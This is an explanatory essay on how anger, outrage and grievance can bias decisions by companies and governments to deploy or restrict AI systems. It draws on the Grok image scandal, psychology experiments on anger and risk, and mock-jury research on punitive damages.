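# How moral outrage and grievance bias high-stakes decisions to deploy AI

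## What anger, outrage and grievance are, and when they bias a decision

Psychologists have found that angry people tend to see less risk than frightened people do, feel surer of what they think, and look for someone to blame. Companies and governments sometimes decide whether to release, buy, restrict or ban AI systems in the middle of a scandal or a feud. These two facts alone don't show that decisions made in anger were bad, because people also get angry about things that really are wrong.

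### Anger, moral outrage and grievance

Anger here means the emotion people feel when they have been wronged or obstructed, hold someone responsible, and want to act against them. Having someone to hold responsible makes a large difference. In a 2025 experiment, *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, participants imagined being pranked and rated their anger. They then learned either that the prankster had singled them out or that they had been picked by chance. Anger rose by an average of 1.67 points among those singled out and barely changed among the others, a difference of 1.37 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

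In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were getting it to digitally undress real people in photographs. Daisy Dixon, one of the women pictured, told the BBC that she felt "humiliated". In the BBC report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, she also objected that Musk's complaints about censorship deflected attention from violence against women. She didn't use the word "angry", but she described a wrong done to her and people responsible for it, which are the parts of anger.

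Moral outrage is anger at a perceived violation of a moral standard, and people can feel it without being harmed themselves. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, described protests from governments around the world, whose officials could be outraged by the images without appearing in them. *Moved by Social Justice*, a study of collective action for racial equality, says that members of advantaged groups can also feel anger on behalf of people worse off.

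Grievance lasts longer than anger or outrage. It is a settled belief that a particular person or group has wronged you and has not made up for it, and a person can hold it calmly. The public relations firm Edelman measures a less specific form in an annual survey. Edelman's *Violence and Spread of Disinformation Now Seen as Legitimate Tools for Change* (2025) reported that six in ten respondents had a moderate or high level of grievance, which the firm defines as a belief that government and business harm them and serve narrow interests while the wealthy benefit. According to the CHRO Association (2025), a body for heads of human resources, people with high grievance distrusted the use of AI more. The association implies that grievance caused the distrust, but a correlation in a survey can't establish that.

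Psychologists also sort emotions by where they come from. An incidental emotion comes from something unrelated to the decision, such as the anger a safety officer still feels from a morning row with a landlord when voting on a model release that afternoon. An integral emotion comes from the subject of the decision, as when an official is angry at the company whose product she is judging.

Incidental anger is the easy case because it contains no information about the AI system. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Emotion and Decision Making*, a review of 35 years of research, that such anger still influences people, usually without their noticing, and makes them more willing to blame others who had nothing to do with what caused it.

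It is harder to say whether integral emotion biases a decision, and the same review has evidence on both sides. Patients with injuries to a frontal brain region that links emotion to reasoning kept choosing the riskier of two financial options, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understood that it was the worse choice, so a lack of emotion doesn't guarantee good judgment. But people who are afraid of flying may drive instead, which is much more likely to kill them over the same distance. For anger in particular, *From outrage to action* (Turner, Reinhart and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which integral anger went with more careful processing of arguments and incidental anger with more stereotyping and hostility. The paper's own survey measured only integral anger, so it doesn't test that contrast. Most of the anger in disputes over AI looks integral, so nobody can settle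 these disputes simply by discounting emotion.

### Who makes deployment decisions

A deployment decision is a choice to release, withhold, withdraw, buy, restrict or ban an AI system. For example, on 14 January 2026 Musk's social media platform X announced restrictions to stop Grok, which is built into the platform, from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). In a company, executives usually make these decisions.

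Governments have more kinds of tools. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI, according to Dawn's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened one into X and could seek a court order blocking the site if the company did not comply. The European Union wrote a general rule into its AI Act, which has prohibited AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without consent, along with child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Ministries and armies also buy AI systems, and refusing to buy one is also a deployment decision.

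Campaigners seldom hold any of these powers. They decide what to demand (a boycott, a pause, a ban), and their anger affects the outcome by influencing the people who can grant those demands.

### A simple model, and four ways to get it wrong

Someone who cares only about consequences should deploy an AI system if B is greater than p times L, where B is the benefit of using the system, p is the chance that it causes a serious harm, and L is the size of the loss if it does. Suppose B = 10 and L = 500, measured in the same units.

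| Estimate of p | Expected loss (p × L) | Punishment motive | Net value of deploying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5 | none | +5 |
| 3% | 15 | none | −5 |
| 3% | 15 | 6 | +1 |

The break-even point is p = 2%. This example is simplified, since real decisions involve many possible harms and usually allow delay or partial release, but it shows how small an error can change the decision. Very few people can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk by intuition, and a new AI system may have no track record to check that intuition against.

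Anger can affect this sum by changing the estimate of p, by making people too certain of that estimate, by adding a wish to punish, and through group discussion.

Anger can bias the estimate of a risk. It goes with a sense that events are predictable and under human control, and Lerner and colleagues argue that this is why angry people tend to see less risk. The same pattern appeared in a national experiment after the attacks of September 2001. An executive furious at a competitor might therefore estimate a 3% risk at 1% and release a system that should have been held back. But I wouldn't assume that anger always lowers the estimate.

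*Affect-inducing cues in risk messages* restates a formula from risk communication in which perceived risk is the sum of hazard and outrage. Under this formula, unfair or dishonest conduct makes a danger feel bigger than its technical assessment indicates. Someone outraged at an AI company may well overrate the danger of its product. Whether anger leads people to overrate or underrate a danger plausibly depends on the target of their anger.

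Certainty can make a decision worse even when the estimate behind it is right on average. In four studies that Lerner and colleagues describe, Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton found that emotions involving a feeling of certainty, including anger, made people rely more on stereotypes and on a source's expertise, and pay less attention to the quality of arguments. Suppose there is an 80% chance that p is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 3%. The average is 1%, so releasing at once is worth +5. If a test could reveal the true figure beforehand, the company would release four times in five and gain 7.5, and otherwise hold back and get nothing, for an average of +6. The test is therefore worth 1 unit, but an executive who is sure that p is 1% would see no reason to run it.

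A wish to punish can bias a decision even when p and L are both correct. Anger brings an urge to "move against" the person responsible, and the magazine Nautilus describes research in which moral outrage was highly sensitive to what people did but not to the consequences. In the table, the motive worth 6 could belong to a founder who releases a system partly to hurt a rival. An official who wants a company to suffer could make the opposite error, subtracting 6 from a correct value of +5 and refusing a good product at −1. If a penalty makes future harm less likely, that deterrence is a real benefit and belongs in B, not in the 6. Some people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer whatever the consequences, but a decision that a ministry defends on safety grounds should be the same without the 6.

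Discussion also tends to move like-minded groups further in the direction they already leaned, and mock juries have shown something similar with money penalties. This can make a decision more extreme without reversing it. Suppose the typical member of a committee puts p at 2.5%, for a net value of −2.5, and favours a short delay. If an angry meeting moves the estimate to 4%, the net value falls to −10 and a total ban starts to look reasonable. Lerner and colleagues call research on emotion in groups surprisingly scant, given how many high-stakes decisions groups make.

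### The case for outrage

All of this treats anger as a source of error. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2018) argues in *The Aptness of Anger* that we should also ask whether anger is apt, meaning a fitting response to what happened. She starts with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, in which the conservative editor William F. Buckley answered James Baldwin's account of American racism largely by warning that black anger would backfire. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger usually makes things worse, but points out that this doesn't tell us whether it is apt. An unfaithful lover who says "don't be angry, it will only make me cheat more" hasn't addressed whether the anger is a fitting response to the cheating.

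On her account, anger is apt only if there was a genuine moral violation, the angry person knows of it, the anger is a response to it, and the anger is proportionate. Lifelong fury over a white lie about a meal is disproportionate. In the Grok case, a stranger appalled by the sexualised pictures of children would easily meet all four conditions. Someone who has loathed Musk for years, and would have been just as angry about anything else he did, would fail the third, even though the violation was real.

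Srinivasan also rejects the view, held by Martha Nussbaum and many ancient philosophers, that anger has to include a desire for revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to recognise the pain the betrayal caused, without wanting the friend to suffer a broken leg. If Srinivasan is right, only some angry people have the punishment motive in the model.

Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan's argument persuasive but notes that judging anger apt requires an independent theory of what is morally wrong. In a dispute over AI, the two sides may disagree about what is morally wrong. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, rejects the requirement that a person's own reason for anger match the fact that justifies it. Glen Pettigrove worries that even moral anger may impair thinking about the evidence, and this objection bears most directly on deployment decisions.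 Srinivasan replies that anger's net effect on knowledge is an "open, and indeed largely empirical question", since anger can also help people to notice injustice. In a later interview, *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), she stresses that not all anger is apt, and that people with real economic troubles can direct their anger at the wrong target.

Her argument defends the feeling, but a deployment decision needs more than apt anger. Someone's anger at a company that lied about its safety tests can be apt even if their estimate of p is off by a factor of three.

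The psychologists Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara made a more practical defence of outrage in *The Upside of Outrage* (2018), arguing that research had concentrated on its costs. Singal (2018) quotes their main evidence in *Psychologists claim outrage is getting a bad rap*. In two experiments about an ongoing conflict, outrage predicted greater support for nonviolent peacemaking policies. In another study, women who read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs became angrier, and that anger predicted actual participation in collective action for equal pay. In a Penn State release on the paper, Spring says that anger can also signal that one's peers broadly consider an act unjust. She warns in Scientific American's *Can Outrage Be a Good Thing?* that treating the accuser's anger as the real offence protects the accused. An AI company under criticism has an obvious interest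 in treating its critics' anger this way.

Brady and Crockett reply to the three psychologists in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?* They accept that outrage motivates people but doubt that it helps them choose well, because anger makes it harder to weigh risks and long-term consequences. They add that when outrage is very easy to express, it becomes harder to pick out the worthiest causes. The survey by Turner and colleagues, of 1,049 Americans in the weeks before the November 2024 election, gives some support to a mixed view. Among people with little confidence that they could do anything about what angered them, very high anger was associated with more commitment to activism but a lower intention to vote. Among confident people, anger had little association with either.

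The evidence for the benefits of outrage mostly shows that it gets people to act. Whether they act for a well-judged measure varies from case to case. Strong feeling alone does not prove that a decision is biased. Volz and Hertwig (2016) argue that emotions are not rational or irrational in themselves, and that how reasonable their influence is depends on how they fit the environment.

### Four questions to put to a decision

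The following questions are a working test for telling biased decisions from sound ones, since how heated a debate gets is not a reliable guide. They are based on the model above, and nobody has validated them as a measuring instrument.

1. Would the decision stand if a different actor had done the same thing?
2. Did the decision makers record their reasons before they decided?
3. Does the measure fit the stated risk?
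4. Would new evidence change the decision?

A bad answer is only a reason for suspicion. A company's history can be legitimate evidence about p, so treating two companies differently isn't always prejudice. Emergencies leave little time to record reasons, and an angry person can write down a bad reason in advance.

The Grok affair shows that a decision can do well on some of these questions and less well on others. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports the European ban alongside the international outcry over Grok, and outrage may well have helped bring the ban about. The rule does well on the first and third questions, because it applies to any AI system that makes nudified images, whoever built it, and covers the harm that people were angry about without banning chatbots or image generators in general. Enforcement may be its weak point, since 81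 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for it.

The blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia were blunter, since they cut off a whole tool from a single company. They were also temporary, which suggests that both governments were open to changing course. It is hard to know whether either would have blocked a domestic company's product as quickly. X's own restrictions are the hardest to judge, because the company announced them after the California investigation and the foreign blocks had begun. That timing is equally consistent with concern for the people in the pictures and concern for the business.

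## Anger, risk estimates and support for war after September 2001

Much of the evidence that anger makes people see less risk comes from work that the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner began in 2000, and from an experiment that Lerner and three colleagues ran across the United States two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A large replication that came out in December 2025 confirmed part of these findings. It did not confirm the effect of anger on estimates of bad outcomes, which matters most for judging whether an AI system is safe.

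### How anger could spread to unrelated judgments

Before 2000, most psychologists who studied mood and judgment sorted feelings only into good and bad. In a 1983 experiment, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people newspaper stories that put them in a good or a bad mood, then had them estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. Those in a bad mood gave higher numbers. If all that matters is whether a feeling is pleasant, anger should make people gloomier, just as fear does. Lerner and Keltner found this implausible in *Beyond valence* (2000), because a very frightened leader would presumably make different decisions from an angry one.

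Their alternative is the appraisal-tendency account. An appraisal is a quick judgment of how certain a situation is, who or what controls it, and whose fault it is. On this account, if a safety officer argues with her landlord in the morning and votes on a model release in the afternoon, her anger affects the vote in four steps.

1. She appraises the row. People get angry when they feel certain about what happened, think that a person was in control of it, and hold someone else responsible. Fear comes with uncertainty, and with a sense that circumstances are in control.
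2. The anger prepares her to deal with the landlord by steering her attention, memory and judgment towards the problem.
3. This frame of mind outlasts the row. In the afternoon, events still look predictable and controllable to her, although nothing about the model has made them so.
4. Earlier research had found that hazards seem worse when people think of them as unknown or beyond their control. Her leftover sense of certainty and control therefore makes the release look safer.

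A colleague who had spent the morning frightened about a medical test would go through the same steps and see more danger than before.

Lerner and Keltner expected an emotion to stop carrying over into other judgments when someone solves the original problem, or when people start monitoring how they reach their judgments. They cite an experiment in which angry participants punished defendants in unrelated cases more harshly, but only if the criminal who had made them angry had escaped punishment on a technicality. A grievance is unresolved by definition, so on this account it should keep affecting other decisions for as long as it lasts. But the account is about felt emotions, and a grievance that someone holds calmly may not have the same effect.

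### The first tests

For *Beyond valence*, Lerner and Keltner gave 97 students at the University of California questionnaires on how prone they were to fear and anger. The students then estimated how many Americans died each year from 12 causes, including brain cancer, strokes and floods, with the hint that car accidents killed 50,000. Angry people also tend to be fearful (the correlation was 0.48), so the researchers estimated the influence of each emotion with the other held constant. More fearful students gave higher estimates, and angrier students gave lower ones.

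Both effects were small. The published statistics give partial correlations of 0.24 for fear and −0.20 for anger, so anger accounted for about 4% of the variation that fear left unexplained. The result for anger was only just statistically significant. Because the study measured temperament, it couldn't show that anger caused the lower estimates.

*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reported four more studies. In the first, 75 students considered a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, so both save 200 on average. Fearful students leaned towards the certain option and angry students towards the gamble.

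In the second study, 601 people rated their own chances of various life events, such as having a heart attack before 50 or marrying someone wealthy, relative to the chances of people like them. Angry people were optimistic, and their ratings were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The third study, with 118 participants, found that angry and fearful people differed much more about ambiguous events than about events that were clearly controllable and certain, or clearly neither. The fourth study provides the strongest evidence of causation, because Lerner and Keltner made participants angry or afraid instead of measuring their usual levels of anger and fear. The angered participants were again more optimistic than the frightened ones, and a sense of control helped explain the difference, as the account predicts.

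All of these events concerned the participants themselves. In *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*, a review of the field, Lerner and Tiedens (2006) point out that chronically angry people have more heart trouble, more divorces and more difficulty at work, yet rate themselves as less likely than average to have these problems. In their view, angry people expect to prevail whatever happens, but aren't optimistic about the world in general. In one experiment they describe, angered participants expected more traffic jams in Boston than saddened participants did.

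### The national experiment of November 2001

Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff tested these ideas in a country that was already angry and afraid. Their 2003 paper, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, reports on 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 from a nationally representative panel, who took part at home between 10 and 29 November 2001.

The researchers randomly assigned people to an anger, fear or sadness condition. Those in the anger condition had to describe the one thing about the attacks that made them most angry, if possible in such a way that someone reading it might get angry too (Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, 2006, *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*). Each group also saw news reports that matched its emotion, such as one on bioterrorism for fear and one on people celebrating the attacks for anger.

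Participants then judged how likely various events were in the following 12 months. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) lists five terrorism-related risks, such as being injured in an attack, and three "routine" ones, such as being the victim of some other violent crime. Fear raised people's estimates and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. The same pattern appeared in the emotions people had before anyone tried to change them. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. Anger about the attacks also affected estimates of unrelated risks such as catching flu.

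This is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire given to students. Random assignment means the emotional prompts caused the differences, and the sample resembled the country's population. The manipulation was also mild. On a scale from 0 to 8, average anger was 5.40 in the anger condition and 4.82 in the sadness condition. A clear weakness is that the study had no neutral group, because the researchers thought nobody could feel neutral about the attacks. A gap between angry and frightened people could therefore come from anger lowering estimates, fear raising them, or both.

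Both groups greatly overestimated the danger. Respondents put their own chance of being hurt by terrorism within a year at around 20%, which would have meant about 57 million injured Americans. Anger lowered the estimates and so made them more accurate, although it gave people no good reason to lower them. Whether the same effect would help or hurt a decision about AI depends on whether the risk estimate was too high to begin with.

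ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry rated the risk of further attacks lower than frightened people did, yet supported tougher policies. If support for tough policies depended only on perceived danger, the angry people should have wanted milder measures. They must have had another reason, perhaps a wish to punish or confidence that tough policies would succeed, but it is hard to tell which from the policies they favoured. The same combination would be a warning sign in AI policy, because an official who demands the harshest restriction while giving a fairly low estimate of the risk probably has some other reason for wanting it.

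The same researchers returned to the panel a year later. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) found that making people angry again lowered their estimates of future risk, the estimates they remembered giving in 2001, and their judgments of how great the past year's risks had been. According to Lerner and Tiedens, anger this time reduced estimates relative to a neutral condition as well as to fear, which partly addresses the weakness of the first study.

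People's judgments had changed over the year without their noticing, and an intensive attempt to correct their memories failed. Fischhoff warned that citizens who let themselves get angry may exaggerate the chances that anti-terror programmes will succeed, and that anyone judging a past decision should consult historical records instead of memory (quoted in Medical News Today, 2005). The second warning also applies to AI companies. After an accident, executives may sincerely but wrongly recall that they thought the risk was tiny, or that they worried about it all along, and only something they wrote down beforehand can reliably show what they thought at the time.

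### What the 2025 replication found

Researchers had cited the 2001 paper almost 5,000 times by March 2022, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Some of its evidence was also weak, with p-values of 0.055 and 0.08 even on one-tailed tests, which are more lenient than two-tailed ones. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, therefore repeated its first three studies with 780 Americans recruited online. Theirs was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before data collection and the researchers could not quietly change their tests to suit the results.

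Participants rated how angry, fearful, happy and hopeful they generally were. They also rated their own chances of 23 life events relative to those of similar people, on a scale from −4 to 4, and answered the disease problem, with a thousand times as many lives at stake, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives the results for anger from Lu and colleagues' full manuscript. Positive numbers always mean more optimism or more willingness to gamble.

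| Judgment | Simple correlation with anger | Change per extra point of anger, with fear and happiness held constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimism about all events | −0.15 | +0.22 |
| Optimism about good events | +0.06 | +0.68 |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Optimism about ambiguous events | −0.05 | +0.51 |
| Optimism about unambiguous events | −0.19 | +0.10 |
| Preference for the gamble | +0.10 | +0.42 |

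The right-hand column follows the method of the original studies, and most of the published conclusions rest on it. Angrier people were more optimistic overall, and especially about good and ambiguous events, as the account predicts. But they were less optimistic about bad events such as cancer, car theft and being sued. Each extra point on a four-point anger scale went with a drop of a fifth of a point on a nine-point scale, which is a small effect but in the opposite direction from the one the account predicts. There was no clear effect for unambiguous events.

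The published abstract also says that the replication did not support the account for risk preference, which could mislead readers interested only in anger. The account predicts that fearful people avoid gambles and angry people seek them. Fear had no clear association with the choice, so the prediction as a whole failed, but angrier people did tend slightly more toward the gamble. The simple correlation was 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 that Lu and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

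Before any adjustment, angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall, as the left-hand column shows. Anger is associated with more optimism only after adjusting for fear and unhappiness, which many angry people also felt. This adjustment is a fair way to isolate the effect of anger. But an angry board member may also be afraid and unhappy, so the unadjusted figures may better predict what that person will think.

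The finding about ambiguous events may also largely repeat the finding about good events, rather than show an effect of ambiguity. Four of the seven events that Lerner and Keltner had classed as ambiguous were good ones, such as doubling one's income. When Lu and colleagues reclassified the events using their own participants' ratings, six of the seven ambiguous events were good.

However, the replication leaves the older work partly intact, because it measured how angry people generally are and did not make anybody angry. The researchers left out the fourth study of 2001, which induced emotions, because they thought it belonged in a well-controlled laboratory. The replication also does not challenge the national experiment of 2001, which induced anger too. Irritable people may also have good grounds for expecting some bad events, since they do have more heart trouble and more divorces. In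 that case their pessimism would be partly realistic, and would be weak evidence about the effects of a sudden burst of anger.

Chris Chambers, who oversaw the peer review, recommended the paper after two reviewers had asked for fairly minor changes. He gave his recommendation a fair title, *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024).

### Why bad events matter most for AI risk

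In the simple model of deployment (release if the benefit B is greater than p times L), p is the chance of a serious harm. If anger lowered people's estimates of p, an angry executive would tend to release too much. But if the replication is right about bad events, anger might leave those estimates unchanged or even raise them slightly.

Anger could still cause a reckless release by inflating the estimated benefit. Suppose that B is 10, L is 500 and p is 3%. The expected loss is 15, which exceeds the benefit, so the system should stay in the lab. An executive whose anger makes success look more likely might put the benefit at 16 and conclude that release has a net value of +1. Her estimate of the danger would be right, so a safety reviewer would have to check the sales forecast as well as the risk assessment to find the error.

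It also matters who would be harmed. The bad events in the replication could all happen to the participants themselves, while the harms from an AI system mostly fall on users and strangers. The student study of 2000 came closer to this because it asked about deaths across the whole country, and the angrier students did give lower estimates. If anger mainly makes people think that they themselves will prevail, an angry executive might be confident that their own team will catch problems but still expect plenty of accidents from a competitor. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies tested how people judge the harm that a product they control could do to others.

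### When people are angry at the thing they are judging

Most experiments on anger and risk use incidental anger, because it is hard, and sometimes unethical, to make people angry about a real decision. Researchers then assume that integral anger, which is about the decision itself, works the same way. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, tested this assumption in a preregistered meta-analysis of eight experiments with 5,336 participants. They kept the emotion the same and varied whether the risks people rated were related to what had made them angry.

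Incidental anger lowered people's estimates of risk, while integral anger raised them. When both kinds of an emotion shifted estimates in the same direction, the integral kind had a larger effect. This evidence is preliminary, but it is a serious problem for applying the older results directly to disputes over AI, where most of the anger is integral because it is about AI companies and their products.

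It is also hard to reconcile with the national experiment. Participants there wrote about their anger at the terrorist attacks and then estimated the risk of terrorism. Small and colleagues describe that anger as integral, yet it lowered the estimates. A sense of control may explain this. In November 2001 the United States was already fighting in Afghanistan, so an angry American might reasonably have felt that someone was dealing with the danger. A person who is angry at a company and can do nothing about what it releases may feel no such control. The appraisal-tendency account gives control a central role, so this explanation would preserve the account but limit where it applies. The explanation still needs a direct test.

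If it is right, the direction of the bias depends on what people are angry at and what they are judging. An executive who is furious with a rival may well see too little risk in her own product, because her anger comes from an outside source and she has a good deal of control. An official who is furious with a company may see too much risk in that company's product, and public outrage can likewise raise the perceived danger of a hated technology. A single correction for anger, such as adding a bit to the risk estimate if people seem angry, would make some of these decisions worse.

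### Certainty, blame and careless thinking

The account also predicts that angry people feel surer of their views, and the evidence for this is more consistent. In one of Tiedens and Linton's studies, angry participants relied more on superficial features of a message than worried participants did, although both emotions are unpleasant. Lerner and Tiedens review similar results. Angry people made more stereotyped judgments than people in a sad or neutral mood. In fictional injury cases, angered participants used fewer of the relevant facts to decide what a defendant deserved, and they punished more harshly.

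Anger also affects which arguments people find convincing. In a study of appeals for a higher city sales tax, angry participants found arguments about infuriating consequences, such as longer traffic delays, more persuasive than sad arguments about the suffering of infants with special needs. After a public fight with a competitor, an AI company's board might likewise give more weight to a story about the competitor's bad behaviour than to a report about vulnerable users.

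Angry people also look harder for someone to blame. Small and colleagues had five assistants read what participants in the national experiment had written about the attacks. The assistants didn't know which condition each participant was in. In the anger condition, 73.1% of people mentioned at least one cause, compared with 33.3% in the sadness condition, though both groups wrote about the same number of words. Three-quarters of the causes people named were the terrorists, 7% were the US government or people in it, and 4% were lax security.

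Some of this gap may come from the question, since "Why does it make you so angry?" invites a person to name a culprit more directly than "Why does it make you so sad?" does. The result also complicates the idea that anger makes people mentally lazy, because the angry participants gave more explanations than the sad ones and blamed both situations and individuals more often. But people can name several causes without weighing them. Investigating an AI accident requires knowing which possible causes mattered, and an angry investigator could list many culprits and still be too sure about the first.

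### Whether anger makes people gamble

Some experiments have measured people's choices to take risks, rather than their estimates of risk. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) made people angry by having them write about something that had angered them and then watch an infuriating film clip. The participants then pumped up balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned five cents, but the balloon could burst at any pump, and its earnings would then be lost. Unlike in the disease problem, participants weren't given the odds and had to learn them from experience, as the makers of a new AI system would.

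In three small experiments with 248 participants in total, anger had no reliable overall effect on risk-taking. It did increase risk-taking among men by 0.54 standard deviations, which would mean the average angry man took more risk than about 70% of calm men, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). Among women, the estimate was −0.21 standard deviations and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

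The three experiments also produced somewhat different results. In the first, anger increased risk-taking, with no sign of a difference between the sexes. In the second, the clearest effect was that angry women took fewer risks than calm women. Only the third showed a clear increase among men. Most of the participants were young adults, so the results are a weak basis for predicting how a 55-year-old male chief executive would behave in a meeting about whether to release an AI system.

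Angry men also earned more money than calm men, because people who play this game usually stop pumping too early. As with the terrorism estimates, anger pushed people in one direction, and whether that was a mistake depended on how the experimenters had set the payoffs.

Anger may not be the only emotion that increases appetite for risk. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state in 307 students and measured their appetite for risk. Students in the neutral state had the lowest scores, and being emotional in general raised them. However, a 2022 meta-analysis of experiments, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that anger increased people's preference for risky and uncertain options, but found no such evidence for sadness, fear or positive emotions. Bad news alone doesn't seem to have this effect. *Negative news exposure does not affect risk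 or ambiguity aversion* (2025) reported no effect on either in two preregistered studies, although the news caused general negative feeling and not anger in particular.

There is moderately good evidence that anger can make some people take more risks. The effect is not large and may occur mostly in men, and the stakes in the laboratory were a few dollars.

### From anger to support for war

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the largest decision that followed the September 2001 attacks. *On the Distinct Political Effects of Anxiety and Anger* (Leonie Huddy, Stanley Feldman and Erin Cassese, 2007) used survey data to distinguish how anxiety and anger were related to Americans' attitudes to the war. Anxious people saw the war as riskier and supported it less, while angry people saw it as less risky and supported it more.

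This matches the national experiment well. It also concerns the risks of taking an action rather than the risks of being attacked, which is closer to the position of someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system. But it is a correlation, and people who had already decided that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had to be removed from power could have become angrier at him and played down the dangers of war as a result.

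*Revenge in US Public Support for War against Iraq* (Peter Liberman and Linda Skitka, 2017) found that Americans who wanted revenge for September 11 were more likely to support war against Iraq, a country that had not carried out the attacks. This fits the appraisal-tendency account of anger whose original target has gone unpunished, since Osama bin Laden was still at large. A simpler explanation is that many Americans wrongly believed Saddam Hussein had helped with the attacks. If so, correcting that belief might have redirected their anger. Correction would have done much less to change the views of people who wanted to attack someone and did not care whom.

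Similarly, people angry about one AI company's conduct may support restrictions on another because they have mixed up which company did what, or because they now resent the whole industry. Those who mixed up the companies should change their minds when they learn the facts.

Later work has used experiments to test cause and effect more directly. Carly Wayne (2023) argues in *Terrified or Enraged?* that terrorist attacks provoke anger as well as fear in the public, and that the anger drives demands for retaliation. Small and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2006 that a focus on culprits might prompt a desire for retaliation, while a focus on loss might prompt help for the victims. This was a conjecture, because their experiment measured whom people blamed but did not ask what they wanted done about it.

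The respondents in all of this research were members of the public, who could not order an invasion. Public anger can make a war politically easier to start, but this doesn't show whether President George W. Bush or his advisers underestimated its risks because they were angry. They had intelligence reports and strategic aims that predated the attacks. They also had to justify themselves to critics, which can weaken the effects of anger on judgment. They could also have misjudged the risks while calm. To show that anger distorted an official's decision, one would need to know in some detail what that official believed about the risks at the time, and what they would have believed if they had not been angry. Given what Fischhoff and colleagues found about memory, minutes and memos from before the invasion are better evidence of what officials believed than the participants' later accounts.

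## Mock juries: how discussion turns outrage into heavier penalties

Nearly all the experiments on anger and risk tested people one at a time, whereas companies and governments usually make big decisions in meetings. The best evidence on how discussion affects outrage comes from volunteers acting as American jurors. An American jury that finds a company responsible for an injury can order it to pay compensation, and can add punitive damages, a further sum meant to punish especially bad conduct. Jurors get very little guidance on how large that sum should be. Researchers can also give the same case to hundreds of mock juries, which no court can do.

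### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about money

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested whether jurors disagree about how badly a company has behaved, or only about how to turn that judgment into money. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each, according to *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), their earlier account for lawyers. Each person read ten stories in which a customer sued a firm over an injury. The size of the firm varied in every story, and the severity of the injury varied in four, which made 28 versions in all. Participants had to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation.

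One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another rated how severely the firm should be punished, also from 0 to 6, and a third set punitive damages in dollars. To estimate how well juries would agree, the researchers drew 12 answers at random for each case and treated the median as the verdict. They repeated this many times and correlated the sets of 28 verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

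| What the simulated juries judged | Correlation, 12 members | Correlation, 30 members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outrage | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Men and women, rich and poor, and Black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the cases almost identically by how much punishment the firms deserved, with a typical correlation of 0.99 between groups. Women were slightly harsher than men. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book that collected these studies, the law professor Neal Feigenson (2003) points out that the 0.99 is less surprising than it looks, because averaging over large groups removes individual differences. The correlation between individuals was only 0.5 to 0.6.

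All the stories were about injured customers, and Sunstein and colleagues warned that the consensus might not extend to subjects such as racial discrimination. I expect less agreement about AI too, because the two sides in many AI disputes disagree about what counts as a wrong.

The dollar awards were far less consistent. For a serious injury caused by a large firm, the median simulated jury awarded $2 million, but the range that covered 95% of juries ran from $500,000 to $15 million. The researchers attribute this to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit, and to jurors not being told what a typical award is. The 0-to-6 rating scale has a maximum and labels explaining its ends. Psychologists had already found that people asked to put numbers on the brightness of lights or the loudness of noises disagree widely unless they get a reference value, called a modulus, because each person has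 to make one up. In *The outrage heuristic*, a review of this research, Sunstein (2024) gives the example of a group that rates a firm's misconduct at four and might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

If this explanation is right, jurors should rely on any number they are given. They did so in a later experiment that Feigenson describes, in which a lawyer in an environmental case asked for either $15–50 million or $50–150 million. The median juror awarded $15 million after the lower request and $50 million after the higher one, though the conduct was identical.

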